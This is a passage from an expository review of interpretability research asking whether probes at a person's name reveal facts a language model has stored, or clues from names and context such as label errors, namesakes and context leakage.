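Gurnee and colleagues give no figure for $e$, but anyone with access to the passages could estimate it from a sample. If 20 labels out of 200 are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take four percentage points. Reading the passages where a probe predicts a different label with high confidence finds errors faster, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of $e$, and it misses every wrong label that the probe also predicts.

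Kantamneni and colleagues found label errors in this way in CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A sparse autoencoder unit that seemed to detect ungrammatical text kept responding to sentences labelled "grammatical". Many of these were in fact ungrammatical, and an ordinary logistic probe flagged them too. When three large language models then judged 1,000 random sentences, their majority verdict differed from the original label for 25% of them, compared with 13% in an earlier check by native speakers. The gap between these figures is a reason to be cautious about automatic judges, especially for names, because a model asked who "Michael Jordan" is in a vague passage may also choose the most famous one.

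### Labelling the person instead of the string

A more thorough solution is to identify the person each passage refers to before looking up the label. Wikipedia editors have already done much of this work. When an article mentions the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, an editor can link his name to the article about him, which corresponds to a single Wikidata entry. The label then comes from that entry, even if the basketball player's entry is longer. Links also mark where a name begins and ends, so a search for the city of Paris does not pick up the last word of "Notre-Dame de Paris".

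*platovec*, a dataset for studying how language models represent people, places and other entities, takes this approach. It combines Wikipedia's text and links with names, alternative names and properties from Wikidata, and marks where each entity occurs in a document. The alternative names would help with names like "John Kennedy", which differ from the title of the entry.

Using Wikipedia links to identify people restricts the dataset to those with a Wikipedia article and to encyclopedic prose, which often gives a person's occupation right next to the name. Editors usually link only the first mention in an article, so later mentions need further processing. The Pile also contains Wikipedia, so Pythia may have seen many of the passages during training.

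For other kinds of text, such as emails and court opinions, a researcher can use entity linking, in which a program uses the words around a name to choose the most likely entry in a database. This takes more computation than string matching, and the program makes mistakes, often in favour of well-known people. The passages it matches with high confidence also tend to contain the most information about the person. Keeping only those passages would make the labels more accurate, but a probe could then more easily predict the labels from the text alone.

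An easier option is to drop every name that belongs to more than one Wikidata entry. This would miss namesakes who have no entry and remove many famous people. The remaining names would also be unusually distinctive. A rare surname can almost identify a person by itself, as with Thelonious Monk, so the researcher would be removing label errors by selecting names with more informative surnames. None of these methods helps with people who have several occupations. The dataset needs either to allow more than one label per person or to leave out anyone with more than one of the six occupations.

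### Later uses, in running text and as bare names

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI also used these datasets to test sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they put together 61 yes-or-no tasks to check whether their autoencoders had found features one would expect a language model to have. Eight of the tasks come from the Wikidata sets and cover the six occupations, sex or gender, and whether the person is alive. Another 21, on two-word phrases such as "social security", also come from Gurnee and colleagues. For each task, the OpenAI researchers fitted a logistic probe with a single weight to every unit of the autoencoder and recorded the lowest loss across units. They did this with autoencoders for GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The largest autoencoder had 16 million units.

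Here the labels serve to score the autoencoder, not to measure what the language model knows about journalists. Gao and colleagues point out that the score rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural. They also used a context of 64 tokens in all their experiments, half the length of the original passages, so less of the text before a name would be available.

Wrong labels limit this score too. If a share $e$ of the labels is flipped at random, even a unit that tracks the truth perfectly cannot push the average loss below

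$$-e \ln e - (1 - e)\ln(1 - e)$$

which is 0.33 for $e = 0.1$. Always predicting a probability of one sixth, without looking at any activation, gives 0.45 on the original occupation sets. Label errors can therefore hide much of the difference between a good autoencoder and a poor one.

Kantamneni and colleagues included nine Wikidata tasks in their collection of 113, adding political party to OpenAI's eight. They changed three things that affect how their results compare with the originals. Their probes used only the last token of the prompt, which in these passages is the final name token, so they did not have to combine several surname tokens. Their standard experiments used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whereas the original occupation sets had one positive in six. They also used newer models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Since the Pile is public, its test passages may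 have been in these models' training data. The labels for "alive" also go out of date, and a newer model may have been trained on text about deaths that happened after the labels were made.

For sports, Kantamneni and colleagues took athletes from Stathead, a sports statistics database, instead of the Wikidata set. They gave the model only the name, such as "Jimmy Butler". With no surrounding text, the only clues to the sport are the name itself and whatever the model's weights associate with it.

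When the input is only a name, there is no passage that could be about someone else, so the label belongs to the person on the list. But the name alone doesn't identify which person is meant. For example, two players called Will Smith have appeared in baseball's major leagues. A passage about a pitcher's injury could give a model enough context to distinguish the player from the actor. Given only the name, the model will probably process it as the actor's, and a baseball probe that outputs "no" is then counted as wrong even though the label is accurate. This may happen fairly often for common names, because lists of athletes include many obscure players.

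A bare name also puts its last token near the start of the input, where activations can be unusual. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the residual stream is more than ten times as large at the first position as elsewhere, except in the earliest layers and the last. They also found that activations at later positions are harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct, perhaps because the model has more information to store there. A one-token name with nothing before it would be at the first position. Longer names avoid this, but a probe trained on bare names may still work less well on names in running text, and vice versa.

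The tasks are still available. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* packages the collection of Kantamneni and colleagues as a Python library, which can test any autoencoder that loads in SAELens, a widely used toolkit. Someone can therefore score a new autoencoder on "journalist" without looking at the names or how they were labelled.

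## The view that the model looks the fact up at the end of the name

If the labels are right and a probe at the final name token predicts them well, the most ambitious explanation is that the model looked the person up at that token. Its early layers would have combined the tokens of the name, retrieved stored information about whoever has that name, and added it to the residual stream, where the probe detected it. The probe's score would then reflect what the model learned about people in training.

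### People the probe has never seen

The argument for this explanation depends on testing the probe on new people. Let $n$ be a name, $c$ the text before it and $\theta$ the model's weights. The activation $h$ at the final name token depends only on these three things, so $h = g_\theta(c, n)$, and the probe computes $w \cdot h + b$. If the researcher trained the probe on other people, $w$ and $b$ cannot contain this person's occupation and at most reflect patterns that hold across people.

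Let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy that a predictor could reach on the test people using $c$, $n$ and complete information about everyone except the test people. A probe that reliably exceeds $a^*$ must be using facts about individual test people, and those facts can only have come from $\theta$. If three sports are equally common, and the names and texts give no hint, $a^*$ is one third. If a probe then identifies the sport of 90% of new athletes, most of its success comes from the model's weights.

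Memorising the training athletes does not help a probe classify a new one. To classify a new basketball player, for example, the probe needs a direction that the player's activation shares with those of the basketball players in the training set. Success on new people therefore also indicates that the model represents the attribute in much the same way for many people.

The logic is sound, but $a^*$ is hard to measure. It covers every clue in the name and the text, including clues that nobody has thought of, so any baseline's score is only a lower bound on it. The case for lookup therefore also needs evidence about what happens inside the model.

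### An embedding for the whole name

The proposed mechanism has three steps. First, attention heads in the earliest layers copy information about the earlier name tokens to the last one. Several early MLP layers then recognise the combination, as in the AND construction, and add the information the model has stored about the person. Finally, attention heads in later layers copy the attribute that the text requires to the position where the model uses it.

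After the second step, the activation at "Jordan" works like an entry in a second embedding table, one for whole names instead of single tokens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls it a multi-token embedding. Each attribute corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and how far the activation extends along one of these directions represents "plays basketball". A linear probe can find such a direction, which would explain why such simple probes work.

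*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, who used the word "de-tokenization" for the way early layers turn split or compound words into something meaningful. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still uses the idea, explaining factual recall with an idealised diagram in which an MLP layer at the "Jordan" token combines the two names and retrieves "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player".

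There is direct evidence for the first step, at least for words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) took pairs of inputs with different first parts and the same second part, and copied the layer-1 attention output from one run into the other. This moved the model's late representation 51% of the way towards the run the output came from for artificially split words, but only 6% of the way for ordinary sequences such as "the cat". So early attention seems to matter most when the parts belong together. A name like "Michael Jordan" is somewhere in between, since it consists of two ordinary words that refer to one person.

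*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the activation at the last token of a name does not in general encode all the name's tokens. When names were reconstructed from activations, however, the last token's activation in middle layers scored up to 64%, against 51% for the average of the token embeddings. The activation therefore contains more than a sum of the token embeddings, and a model could retrieve an occupation even if it lost the spelling.

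### Subject enrichment

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined the second step in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

To see what an activation contains, they treated it as if it came from the final layer and converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary. For GPT-J's activation at the end of "Joe Montana", the top tokens include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The researchers took the top 50 tokens and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. They call this share the attributes rate:

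$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|\,\text{top 50 tokens} \cap \text{words from text about the subject}\,|}{50}$$

The rate at the subject's last token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, or about 25 of 50 tokens. It was much lower in the middle and upper layers at the subject's first token and at the token just after it. The average of the subject's token embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, although the best single token of each subject reached 19.3% and 28.6%.

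Geva and colleagues then set the output of ten consecutive MLP layers to zero at the last subject token. When these were early layers, the attributes rate in later layers of GPT-2 fell by about 88% on average. Zeroing attention layers instead lowered it by less than 30%. They conclude that early MLP layers are mainly responsible for adding attributes to the subject, a process they call subject enrichment.

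The attributes rate is a loose measure of knowledge, because words that occur in text about a person are not always facts about that person. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A model that only associated the name with South-East Asia might produce the same list. Geva and colleagues note that converting activations into vocabulary rankings is approximate, especially in early layers.

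Some of the knowledge may be in attention heads rather than early MLP layers. When an attention layer produced the correct answer at the end of the prompt, the weights of some attention head linked a token of the subject to that answer in about 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. A probe at the name could miss facts that the model adds only at the end of the prompt.

### The athletes study

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's team published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. It was the smallest model that could do this task well for a large number of athletes. The team took athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

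Every prompt began by stating that Tiger Woods plays golf, then continued with an unfinished sentence about another athlete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The golf example improved the model's performance without favouring any of the three possible answers. The text before the name was the same for every athlete, so the model could not have used it to work out which sport that athlete plays.

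The team first looked for the parts of the model that directly change the scores of the three sports at the end of the prompt. A few attention heads accounted for most of this effect, and they mostly attended to the final name token. The most important was head 20 in layer 16. A head applies fixed matrices to whatever it copies, so the team could multiply this head's matrices by the model's output vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football". This gave three directions in the residual stream, which together form a ready-made linear probe. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

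This probe has no training set, so every athlete is new to it. The team did use these athletes to choose the head, but a choice among the model's 1,024 heads conveys at most 10 bits of information. Specifying the sports of 1,500 athletes takes almost 2,400 bits if the three sports are equally common. The answers must therefore have been in the activations, and they were there before the model had read "plays the sport of".

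The same probe, applied to earlier layers, reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. It did only slightly worse when the input was just a start-of-text marker followed by the name. The model therefore seems to retrieve an athlete's sport whenever the name appears, whether or not the text is about sport.

For some athletes, the head attended to the second-to-last token of the name. The team suspects that the first four tokens of a five-token name can be enough to identify a person, and that the lookup then happens before the name ends. If so, a probe at the final name token would be slightly too late for some people.

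### Reducing the model to five MLP layers

The team next removed the parts of the model that the task did not need. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages did little harm, but doing the same to layer 0 or layer 1 did severe harm. The model therefore combines the name's tokens in the first two layers, and the later processing happens at a single position. With bare names as input and attention removed from layer 2 onwards, the probe was right for 85% of athletes at layer 6, and for up to 94% when more layers were included. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowered accuracy by about four more points.

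For names of exactly two tokens, the team could also fix the attention weights at their averages. What remains is simple enough to write down. With first name $a$ and surname $b$,

$$x_2 = E_{\text{first}}(a) + E_{\text{last}}(b) + c_0$$

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad \ell = 2, \dots, 6$$

and the predicted sport is the one whose direction gives the highest score on $x_7$. $E_{\text{first}}$ and $E_{\text{last}}$ are tables with one row per token and $c_0$ is a constant. As Google DeepMind's team reports, this five-layer model names the correct sport for 86% of the athletes it was tested on.

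The first line is an additive score in vector form, so a linear probe on $x_2$ cannot in general pick out several pairs of names at once. The model has to recognise such pairs in the five MLP layers, which contain 51,200 neurons.

The team first tested the simplest explanation of how these layers do it, which it calls single-step detokenization. The hypothesis is that many neurons each detect particular names directly from the two embeddings and add all the facts the model has stored about those people. All three predictions of this hypothesis failed.

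When the team replaced what one layer passed to another with its average, performance dropped significantly, especially for connections that started at layer 2. This suggests that the later layers were using results from the earlier ones. If each neuron needed only the raw name, the five layers would work in parallel.

The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model knew, including his shirt number and his part in the film *Space Jam*, and measured how much each neuron contributed to each fact. For almost every pair of facts, the correlation between the neurons' contributions was very low. The exception was his NBA draft year and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

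Finally, if this view is right, the neurons that feed the sport directions should compute the AND themselves. Measurements before and after the GELU showed that it accounted for only about 23% of the non-linear excess in the median neuron, so most of the combining had already happened in earlier layers.

Under the second hypothesis, hash and lookup, the first few layers scramble each name into a vector that is nearly unrelated to the vectors of other names, even ones that share a token. Later layers then attach a sport to each vector. Because Michael Jordan's vector would be no closer to Michael Smith's than to anyone else's, the later layers could do this without confusing people with similar names. The first few layers could do the scrambling without storing any facts about athletes.

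If this pure form of the view is correct, a probe should do no better than chance during the scrambling layers and then improve suddenly. The team trained logistic probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%, using ten random splits because the dataset is small. Accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step from layer 4 to layer 5. Scrambling should also treat all names alike, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames.

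One result supported a weaker version of this view. The team measured how far each MLP layer's output departs from the equation that every additive function of the two names satisfies. On a scale from 0% for perfectly additive to 100% for no additive structure, most layers scored between 60% and 70%. The residual stream, which still contains the original embeddings, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. The early layers break up the additive structure, but they already contain information about sports as they do so.

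The team did find one neuron with a recognisable role, in layer 5. It separates baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 0.89, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies baseball information already in the residual stream, but its AUC was still 0.83 after the team removed the directions involved in that amplification. It is not specific to baseball, since it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" in Wikipedia text.

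The team reports that it mostly failed to reverse-engineer the five layers, possibly because they contain few meaningful intermediate steps to find. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict George Brett's, so a network can memorise both without such steps. The study therefore gives good evidence of where the sport becomes readable and in what form, but much less evidence of how the model retrieves it. "Lookup" describes how the output of these layers relates to their input, without specifying an algorithm.

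### Single neurons and model size

The baseball neuron responds to an attribute that many people share. Gurnee and colleagues found similar neurons for facts about people, but mainly in larger models. They trained sparse probes on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and reduced the number of neurons each probe could use from 256 to one, which they took to show how concentrated each kind of feature is. The concentration of features such as parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size. Facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, and some aligned with a single neuron only once the model was large enough.

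One proposed explanation is that models learn features in order of usefulness. Recognising verbs helps even a small model, whereas a given person's occupation rarely helps to predict the next word, so only a larger model learns it. But a larger model can also do worse on a one-neuron probe, because with more neurons it can replace one general neuron with several specific ones. If it has a neuron for each sport, a one-neuron probe for "athlete" will do badly even though the neurons together contain the information.

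The trend fits the lookup view, since larger models store facts about more people, but it is weak evidence. Larger models are also better at using the surrounding text, which in these passages can reveal the occupation. Gurnee and colleagues also report the test score of each model's best layer, which can favor larger models because they have more layers to choose from (32 in the largest, six in the smallest). And a neuron for "athlete" may only respond to the result of a lookup in earlier layers.

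### Newer models

According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), there is strong evidence that MLP layers are a place where language models store facts. Most of the studies behind this claim looked at older models, and comparisons with newer ones have complicated it.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models using 100 correctly completed facts for each. In most GPT and LLaMA models, blocking the early MLP layers at the last token of the subject did the most damage, but in LLaMA 3.2-3B and most models of Alibaba's Qwen family, blocking early attention did. The paper concludes that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

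Choe and colleagues' experiments gave conflicting results. When they kept the correct activations but cut off one layer at a time, MLP layers mattered far more than attention layers in every model family. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting off the most important MLP layer reduced the effect by 84%, compared with 8% for the most important attention layer. They put more trust in the test that blocks five consecutive layers, because information can get around a single blocked attention layer.

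The result of that test has another possible explanation. Early attention also brings the name's tokens together, so blocking five early attention layers could leave the last token without information about the rest of the name, which the MLP layers would need to look up the fact. Pythia failed completely without early attention, even though its lookup seems to take place in MLP layers. The result shows that Qwen models depend on early attention, but it does not establish that the facts are stored there.

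Evidence for early MLP neurons in a Qwen model comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one particular person, place or organisation. For each of 200 popular names, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. After standardising the activations against ordinary prompts, they ranked the neurons by

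$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

which favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in one of the first six layers for 99% of the names. The top neuron for Barack Obama usually stayed the same when the researchers misspelled or rephrased his name.

Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level and left recall about Trump almost unchanged. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron at that position. The correct answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63% of cases, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron.

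This partly revises the athletes study, which found no simple set of neurons that detect individual names. The two findings can be reconciled because the newer study used a different model and only very popular names, for which a dedicated neuron may be worthwhile. The effects were weaker in the other six models that Yona and colleagues tested. Multiplying by −3 makes a neuron add the opposite of its usual output instead of just switching it off, so the 12% figure may overstate how much the model depends on that neuron.

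### Choosing people the model gets right

The athletes study began with several thousand athletes and kept only those whose sport the model already predicted correctly, so the full model's accuracy is 100% because of this selection. The simplified versions' scores of 98% and 86% measure how well they reproduce the model's answers, not how many athletes the model knows.

The filter is reasonable, because studying how a model retrieves facts requires facts that it can retrieve, but it weakens the argument from new people. Even a model that had stored no facts about athletes and guessed confidently from the sound of the name would score 100% on the filtered sample, because the filter would keep only the athletes it guessed correctly. A probe that detected the guess at the final name token would do almost as well, even on people outside the probe's training set. In terms of the earlier argument,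 the filter raises $a^*$ because it discards names whose clues point to the wrong sport.

Google DeepMind's team was aware that lucky guesses could be counted as knowledge. If the model chose one of three sports at random for a thousand unknown athletes, it would be right about 333 times. The 50% threshold is meant to reduce this number, since a model that is unsure between three sports will rarely put more than half of its probability on one, but it does not remove confident guesses.

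The discarded athletes could show how common such guesses are. Suppose the model gave more than 50% to the wrong sport for $W$ athletes, all of them guesses, and that confident guesses are right with probability $r$. The number of lucky guesses in the sample is then about

$$W\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

With $W = 200$ (an invented figure) and $r = 1/2$, it would be 200 of the 1,500 athletes, or 13%.

Other findings from the study make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the result. If clues from the first name and the surname simply added up, the sport would be readable from the sum of the two embeddings. It was poorly readable there and became much clearer over the next five layers. This does not rule out guessing altogether, because some clues may depend on the combination of names. For example, a first name and a surname together may suggest where someone comes from.

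Geva and colleagues and Choe and colleagues also used only facts that their models completed correctly, and Yona and colleagues chose popular names. The evidence for lookup is therefore strongest for well-known people about whom the model answers correctly. Gurnee and colleagues did not filter their occupation data in this way. Their scores average over people whose occupations Pythia has learned and people whose occupations it has not, and correct predictions for the second group must come from something other than lookup.

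## The view that the probe reads clues in the name and the surrounding text

A probe can be right about people whose occupations the model never learned, because a name and its surrounding text often allow a good guess. Someone who reads an opera review that ends with "Giulia Ferraro" (an invented name) will probably take her for a singer, even if they have never heard of her. Much of a probe's success may likewise come from two sources that don't require the model to have stored anything about the person. These are name clues, which are statistical links between part of a name and an attribute, and context leakage, where the surrounding text reveals the attribute the probe is meant to find.

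### Clues in names

First names indicate gender and, less reliably, generation. Someone called Ethel is probably older than someone called Kayla. Surnames often indicate where a family comes from. These traits all correlate with the labels. Finnish surnames are more common in ice hockey than in American football, and women make up a larger share of Democratic politicians than of Republican ones. An old-fashioned first name makes it more likely that a person is dead, which may partly explain why Barenholtz could predict years of death from word vectors.

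Even one clue can noticeably raise a score. Suppose that 90% of the athletes in a dataset are men, compared with 50% of everyone else (the shares are invented), and that one person in six is an athlete. A predictor that uses only gender and answers "athlete" for every man has a recall of 0.9, a precision of 0.26, an F1 score of 0.41 and an AUC of 0.70. Always answering "athlete" gives an F1 score of 0.29.

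Several clues together do better. If gender $g$ and origin $o$ are independent of each other within each class, the odds that someone is an athlete are

$$\frac{P(Y \mid g, o)}{P(\text{not } Y \mid g, o)} = \frac{P(Y)}{P(\text{not } Y)} \times \frac{P(g \mid Y)}{P(g \mid \text{not } Y)} \times \frac{P(o \mid Y)}{P(o \mid \text{not } Y)}$$

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 5, and being a man multiplies them by 1.8. If the surname's origin is three times as common among athletes as among others, the odds rise to 1.08 to 1, or a probability of 52%. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which is what a logistic probe computes, so name clues suit a linear probe. The proof that no additive score can be right for everyone doesn't rule this out, because a clue only has to improve the odds.

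There is some evidence that single neurons respond to clues of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates on French text and also on French names in non-French text.

### Guessing from the name in BERT

Research on BERT, an older model that Google released in 2018, shows how easily a guess from a name can be mistaken for knowledge. BERT fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked it for the native language of five French-speaking actors. BERT answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. A test on Marais alone would have suggested that BERT had this knowledge.

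To measure the effect, the researchers removed questions with helpful names from LAMA, a benchmark of factual statements with a blank for the answer. They first deleted every question whose answer is part of the name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. For seven relations about people, including nationality, native language and place of birth, they then had BERT complete a sentence about each part of the name separately, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language". They deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three for either part. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

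The researchers also tested a version of BERT that received a vector for the person or thing in place of the name. They had trained these vectors on Wikipedia's text and links, so this version had no spelling to guess from. The figures are the share of questions for which the model's top answer was correct, averaged over relations:

| Questions | BERT with the name | BERT with a vector instead |
|---|---|---|
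| All | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| Also without helpful personal names | 20.2% | 28.2% |

The second column rules out the explanation that the deleted questions were simply about better-known people. In that case the version with vectors should have lost accuracy too, and it hardly did. Personal names account for only 2.1 of the nine points that ordinary BERT lost, but that figure is an average over all the relations in the benchmark. The name filter applies to seven of them, so the drop within those seven must be larger.

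The test does not show that BERT guessed every deleted answer from the name. BERT may have learned that Jean Marais spoke French and also associated "Jean" with France. The filter also keeps people whose names suggest the wrong answer, which puts a model that combines knowledge with name clues at a disadvantage.

Models with added factual knowledge also lost accuracy. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that *CoLAKE*, for example, dropped from 28.8% to 20.4% on one part of the benchmark. But occupation is not one of the filtered relations, and names are probably a weaker guide to occupation than to language.

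### Famous namesakes

A model can also associate a given name with one famous person who has it. Shwartz and colleagues (*You are grounded!*, 2020) gave the largest GPT-2 model only a given name. For every name except Elizabeth, the model continued with the surname of a prominent person. The probability was well over 50% for Clinton, Trump and Sanders. The effect was strongest after phrases typical of news reports, but for Donald, Hillary and Bernie it was still clear when the text introduced the person as the writer's best friend.

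The researchers also had several models complete sentences that began "[name] is a", and tested how well the name could be predicted from the ending. In one model, the F1 score was 0.92 for Donald and 0.83 for Barack. A model's text about an unknown Donald can therefore depend heavily on the famous one.

A probe could classify an unknown Hillary as a politician for the same reason. The association comes from the model's weights, so it is in a sense stored knowledge, but about someone else. The argument from new people accounts for this, because $a^*$ assumes complete information about everyone except the test people. A baseline trained only on the spelling of names lacks that information, so it would underestimate how much namesakes contribute.

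Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, used such associations to predict nationality. For each name, Inoshita prompted GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, once for up to four famous people with the same or a very similar name, and separately for up to four athletes or entertainers. The prediction was the most common nationality among these people. If the model listed nobody, which happened for 17–18% of names, it predicted the nationality directly.

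On 7,534 names from 99 nationalities, this method was right 81.7% of the time, versus 77.6% for the best other prompting method. In a separate run, removing the recall step lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 75.0%, while removing one of the two prompts lowered it by only 0.2 points.

A more informative baseline for name clues is a linear classifier that receives only runs of one to four characters from the name and was trained on about 60,000 other names. It predicted the right nationality for 48% of people and, in a separate test, the right continent for 77%. No nationality makes up much more than 1% of the data, so guessing the same one every time would almost always be wrong. The spelling of a name therefore contains a lot of information about origin, even when the classifier has no information about the individual.

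The recall method classified Guillermo Cerda, who is Mexican, as Chilean, and Riad Hammadou, who is Algerian, as French. Inoshita attributes such errors to better-known people with the same name but a different nationality. If something similar happens inside a model when it processes a name, the activation for an unknown person will contain the attributes of a famous one. When the label also comes from the most prominent person with that name, as in the Wikidata sets, the evaluation counts the probe's mistake as correct.

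It is unclear how much of the method's success depends on namesakes. The prompts allow exact matches, so when the model recalls a Natalie Cook who is Australian, she may be the person in the dataset. The lookup view also predicts the effect when names are identical, since the model would retrieve facts about whoever it associates with the name. Only recall of people with *similar* names clearly counts as a name clue. The study also prompts one model to list people explicitly, which does not show that models do this whenever they process a name.

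A name is likely to give the probe fewer clues about occupation than about nationality. People who share a surname often come from the same country, but they seldom have the same job.

### What probing only the surname removes

Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this problem by probing only the surname, although attention can still carry clues from the first name to it. Their results suggest that information about gender reaches the surname, since they found individual neurons there that indicate whether a person is male or female. Most English surnames reveal nothing about gender, so the information must have come from the first name, from words such as "she" or "Mr" earlier in the passage, or from stored knowledge about the person.

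The surname contains clues to a person's origin, so probing only the surname does not reduce those clues. If anything, it makes the probe more dependent on them.

Name clues have limits, which is a reason to doubt that they explain everything. Actors and singers from the same country and generation have much the same names, so no statistic about names can separate them reliably. A probe that distinguishes the two with few mistakes must have another source of information. Ice hockey and baseball players differ more in origin, so a good score there is weaker evidence of such a source. Researchers have to measure whether a particular score exceeds what names allow, for example by comparing it with the score of a classifier trained on names alone.

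### Clues in the text

The text before a name can give much better clues than the name itself. The passages in the occupation set are long enough to hold most of a match report. If the last sentence is "The visitors equalised through Daniel Okafor" (another invented name), a reader can tell that he is an athlete. Often the text states the occupation outright, with "Senator" or "the actress" directly before the name.

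The type of document is a clue to a person's occupation. Researchers' names occur in the abstracts of medical papers more often than singers' names do, and the Pile contains many such abstracts. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to particular sources within the Pile, such as US patents, and stay active throughout a passage, whatever the individual words are. A similar neuron for medical abstracts would also be active at the names in them, so in a dataset of names it could be mistaken for a neuron for researchers.

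The same study shows how a dataset can hide what a neuron responds to. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up fewer than half of the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings.

The athlete neurons' response to general sports words also fits both views. The researchers found this response by averaging each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary. A basketball neuron may be active at "Michael Jordan" because the model has retrieved his sport, and a model could well use the same neuron for a player's sport and for the sport itself. But the neuron may also be active because the previous hundred tokens describe a basketball game and attention has copied the topic to his name. So finding an "athlete neuron" is not by itself evidence that the model has stored facts about athletes.

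The neuron for ice hockey players, which seemed to respond to Canadians, matched its label less closely. A probe could still select it. If, as a rough example, half of the hockey players in the set are Canadian, compared with 2% of the other athletes (again invented figures), a neuron that is active for all Canadians and no one else has a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.63. That is almost twice the F1 score of 0.33 for always answering "hockey", even though the neuron misses every Swedish and Finnish player. The activation at a player's name might come from a French-Canadian surname, a mention of Toronto or stored knowledge of where the player was born, but none of these is knowledge that he plays hockey.

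### Attributes that exist only in the prompt

Text can mislead a probe in this way only if the model carries information from earlier sentences to later positions. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Slot Machines* with invented characters, about whom a model cannot have stored anything. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as "brave" or "organized". For example, George watches raindrops on windowpanes and keeps smooth river stones in his pockets, which presumably implies that he is "calm".

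The researchers trained probes on the activations at the full stops, in layer 45 of 64, and tested them on new prompts. At the end of a character's own sentences, the probe predicted the trait almost perfectly, compared with about 7% accuracy from guessing. A probe can therefore accurately predict an attribute of a named person even when the model has no stored knowledge of that person.

The probe could also predict a character's trait from the sentences about the *next* character. Accuracy was lower for characters further back, except for the first one in the list. The model represents the traits of the current and previous characters in largely separate directions, and the probe weights for the two have a correlation of only 0.11.

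People who appear together in a text often have the same job, as in a cast list or a team sheet. If the model carries over "the previous person is an actor" to the next name, a linear probe can also learn to use the direction that represents this information. The probe would usually be right about the next person's occupation, even if the text so far contains nothing else about them.

The model may not use this information in the same way. In another experiment, the prompt contained short sentences such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Bogdan and Lindsey copied activations from a prompt where Alice was tall into one where she was funny. Copying the activations at Alice's sentence made the model more likely to report that someone in the list was tall. Copying those at Bob's sentence had almost no effect on this answer, although Alice's trait was readable there. The activations at Bob's sentence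 did influence the model's answer when it was asked who came after Alice.

The probes in this study used activations at full stops that came after several sentences of description. Full stops seemed to hold trait information more reliably than random tokens did, and the activation at a name may contain less of it. But attention can also copy information to a name, so the result makes context leakage a serious possibility in any dataset of running text. Google DeepMind's study of athletes avoids this problem because the words before the name were the same for every athlete.

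### Using the topic to identify the person

Supporters of the lookup view can reply that a model often *needs* the text to work out who a name refers to. Let $n$ be the name and $c$ the text before it. An ideal reader would estimate the probability of occupation $y$ as

$$P(y \mid n, c) = \sum_{p} P(p \mid n, c)\,P(y \mid p) \;+\; P(u \mid n, c)\,P(y \mid u, n, c)$$

where $p$ runs over the people called $n$ whom the reader knows, and $u$ stands for someone unknown. In the sum, the text helps to identify a person and the occupation comes from memory. In the last term there is nobody to remember, and the reader has to guess from clues.

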